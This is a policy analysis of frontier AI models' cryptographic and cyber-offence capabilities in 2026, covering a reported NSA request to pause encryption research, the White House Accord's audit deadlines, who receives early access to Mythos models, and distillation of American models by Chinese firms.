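VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked for a pause, and it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. According to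 Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

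A weakness in encryption takes longer to repair than an ordinary software flaw, because the same method may be built into billions of devices. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. Information is at risk if

S + M > B

where S is how many years it must stay secret, M is how many years the move to new encryption will take, and B is how many years will pass before someone can break the old kind. If a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years and the move takes 3, the old encryption has to last 13 years. Finishing the move in one year reduces this to 11, but does nothing for messages that an adversary has already recorded.

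The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. She argues for careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view, as does an earlier case described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In July, Anthropic's researchers published an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, so the discovery did no harm and may have kept people from relying on a weak scheme.

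The case for pausing the research is stronger when a weakness affects encryption already in use, since the findings could be stolen before that encryption is replaced. But without the research, defenders would not know which methods to replace first. Tight control over the findings, which the companies say they have adopted, addresses the risk of theft more directly.

### The White House Accord

The main public agreement between the US government and AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the Accord, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the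 companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies must therefore choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors could still be useful, for example by checking how well a company guards its weights and whether it follows its own rules for admitting users. However, a company that hires its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. The Accord's voluntary commitments also do not bind the Chinese makers of open-weight models.

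The government also restricts models less openly. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This secrecy may keep details of dangerous abilities from adversaries, but outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

### Who gains from early access

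The argument for letting defenders use a model first is strongest for the makers of widely used software. If Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw before attackers find it, everyone who installs the update benefits. Defenders also need access urgently. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

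Critics can object that private companies are choosing whom to protect. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners were all based in the United States and included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. When the government first cleared Mythos 5 in June, US organisations again got it before foreign ones. Choosing organisations by how many people depend on their code is reasonable, but it favours large American firms.

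The October tiers partly answer this objection, because any organisation or individual can apply for Defense Access. From 15 December, however, applicants need log-in methods that resist fake websites and may no longer use long-lived access keys. These are sensible precautions against theft, but a town with one technician may struggle to adopt them.

People outside the programme can even be worse off for a while, because each fix reveals a flaw to attackers before slower organisations have installed the fix. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Giving more people access to Mythos would not solve this, since open-source maintainers already receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them.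 Funding repairs may help more, and in August Anthropic created a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

The head start is also short. If open-weight models still trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months, as they did in 2025, one of them would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. The date is uncertain because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

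Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions, may shorten the wait. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $80,000, so price alone will not stop a serious competitor. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026).

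Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Limits on access make hacking skills harder to copy this way, because a developer can't train on answers the service doesn't give. When certain requests looked like distillation, Fable 5 also passed them to a weaker model.

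Attackers' behaviour in autumn 2026 suggests that restrictions solved only part of the problem. The attackers that the NCSC described did not appear to have the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI had held back, but they used cheap open models or resold access to break into many organisations through known flaws. The limits on Mythos therefore offer little protection to an organisation that has not fixed such flaws. They help more once the flaws are fixed, but the organisation should still prepare for attackers to have similar models by early 2027.
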